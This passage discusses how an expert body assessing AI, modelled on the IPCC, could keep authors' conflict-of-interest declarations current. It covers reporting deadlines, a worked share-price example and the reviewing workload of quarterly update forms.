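An AI body that wrote a report in nine months would publish it before the IPCC's rules required the first annual update, so it would rely entirely on authors' promise to report changes promptly. It should therefore set a deadline for reporting changes, such as 14 days, and list the changes authors must report: a job offer, a new grant or supply of credits, a purchase of shares and a new access agreement. It could also ask every author to confirm their declaration before each draft.

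An author's interests can change without any action by the author. If the body let the former employee with 6,000 shares stay under an exception, and investors then valued Northlake at $400 a share, her holding would rise from $1.5 million to $2.4 million. She might not think of this as a new interest. A short confirmation before each draft would give her a reason to check.

More frequent updates mean more work for the volunteer authors and for the people who read their forms. Quarterly updates from 200 authors would produce 800 forms a year. At half an hour each, reading them would take 400 hours, or about ten weeks of one person's time. That is manageable, but authors who had to fill in the whole form every quarter would soon start copying out the previous one. A form that asked only what had changed would take most of them a minute.

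Faster updates would not make the declarations more honest, and a body with a small staff might do better to spend those ten weeks checking a few forms thoroughly. That is a good reason to keep the updates short, but the body would still need them, because even a thorough check in January would miss an access agreement that an author signed in April.
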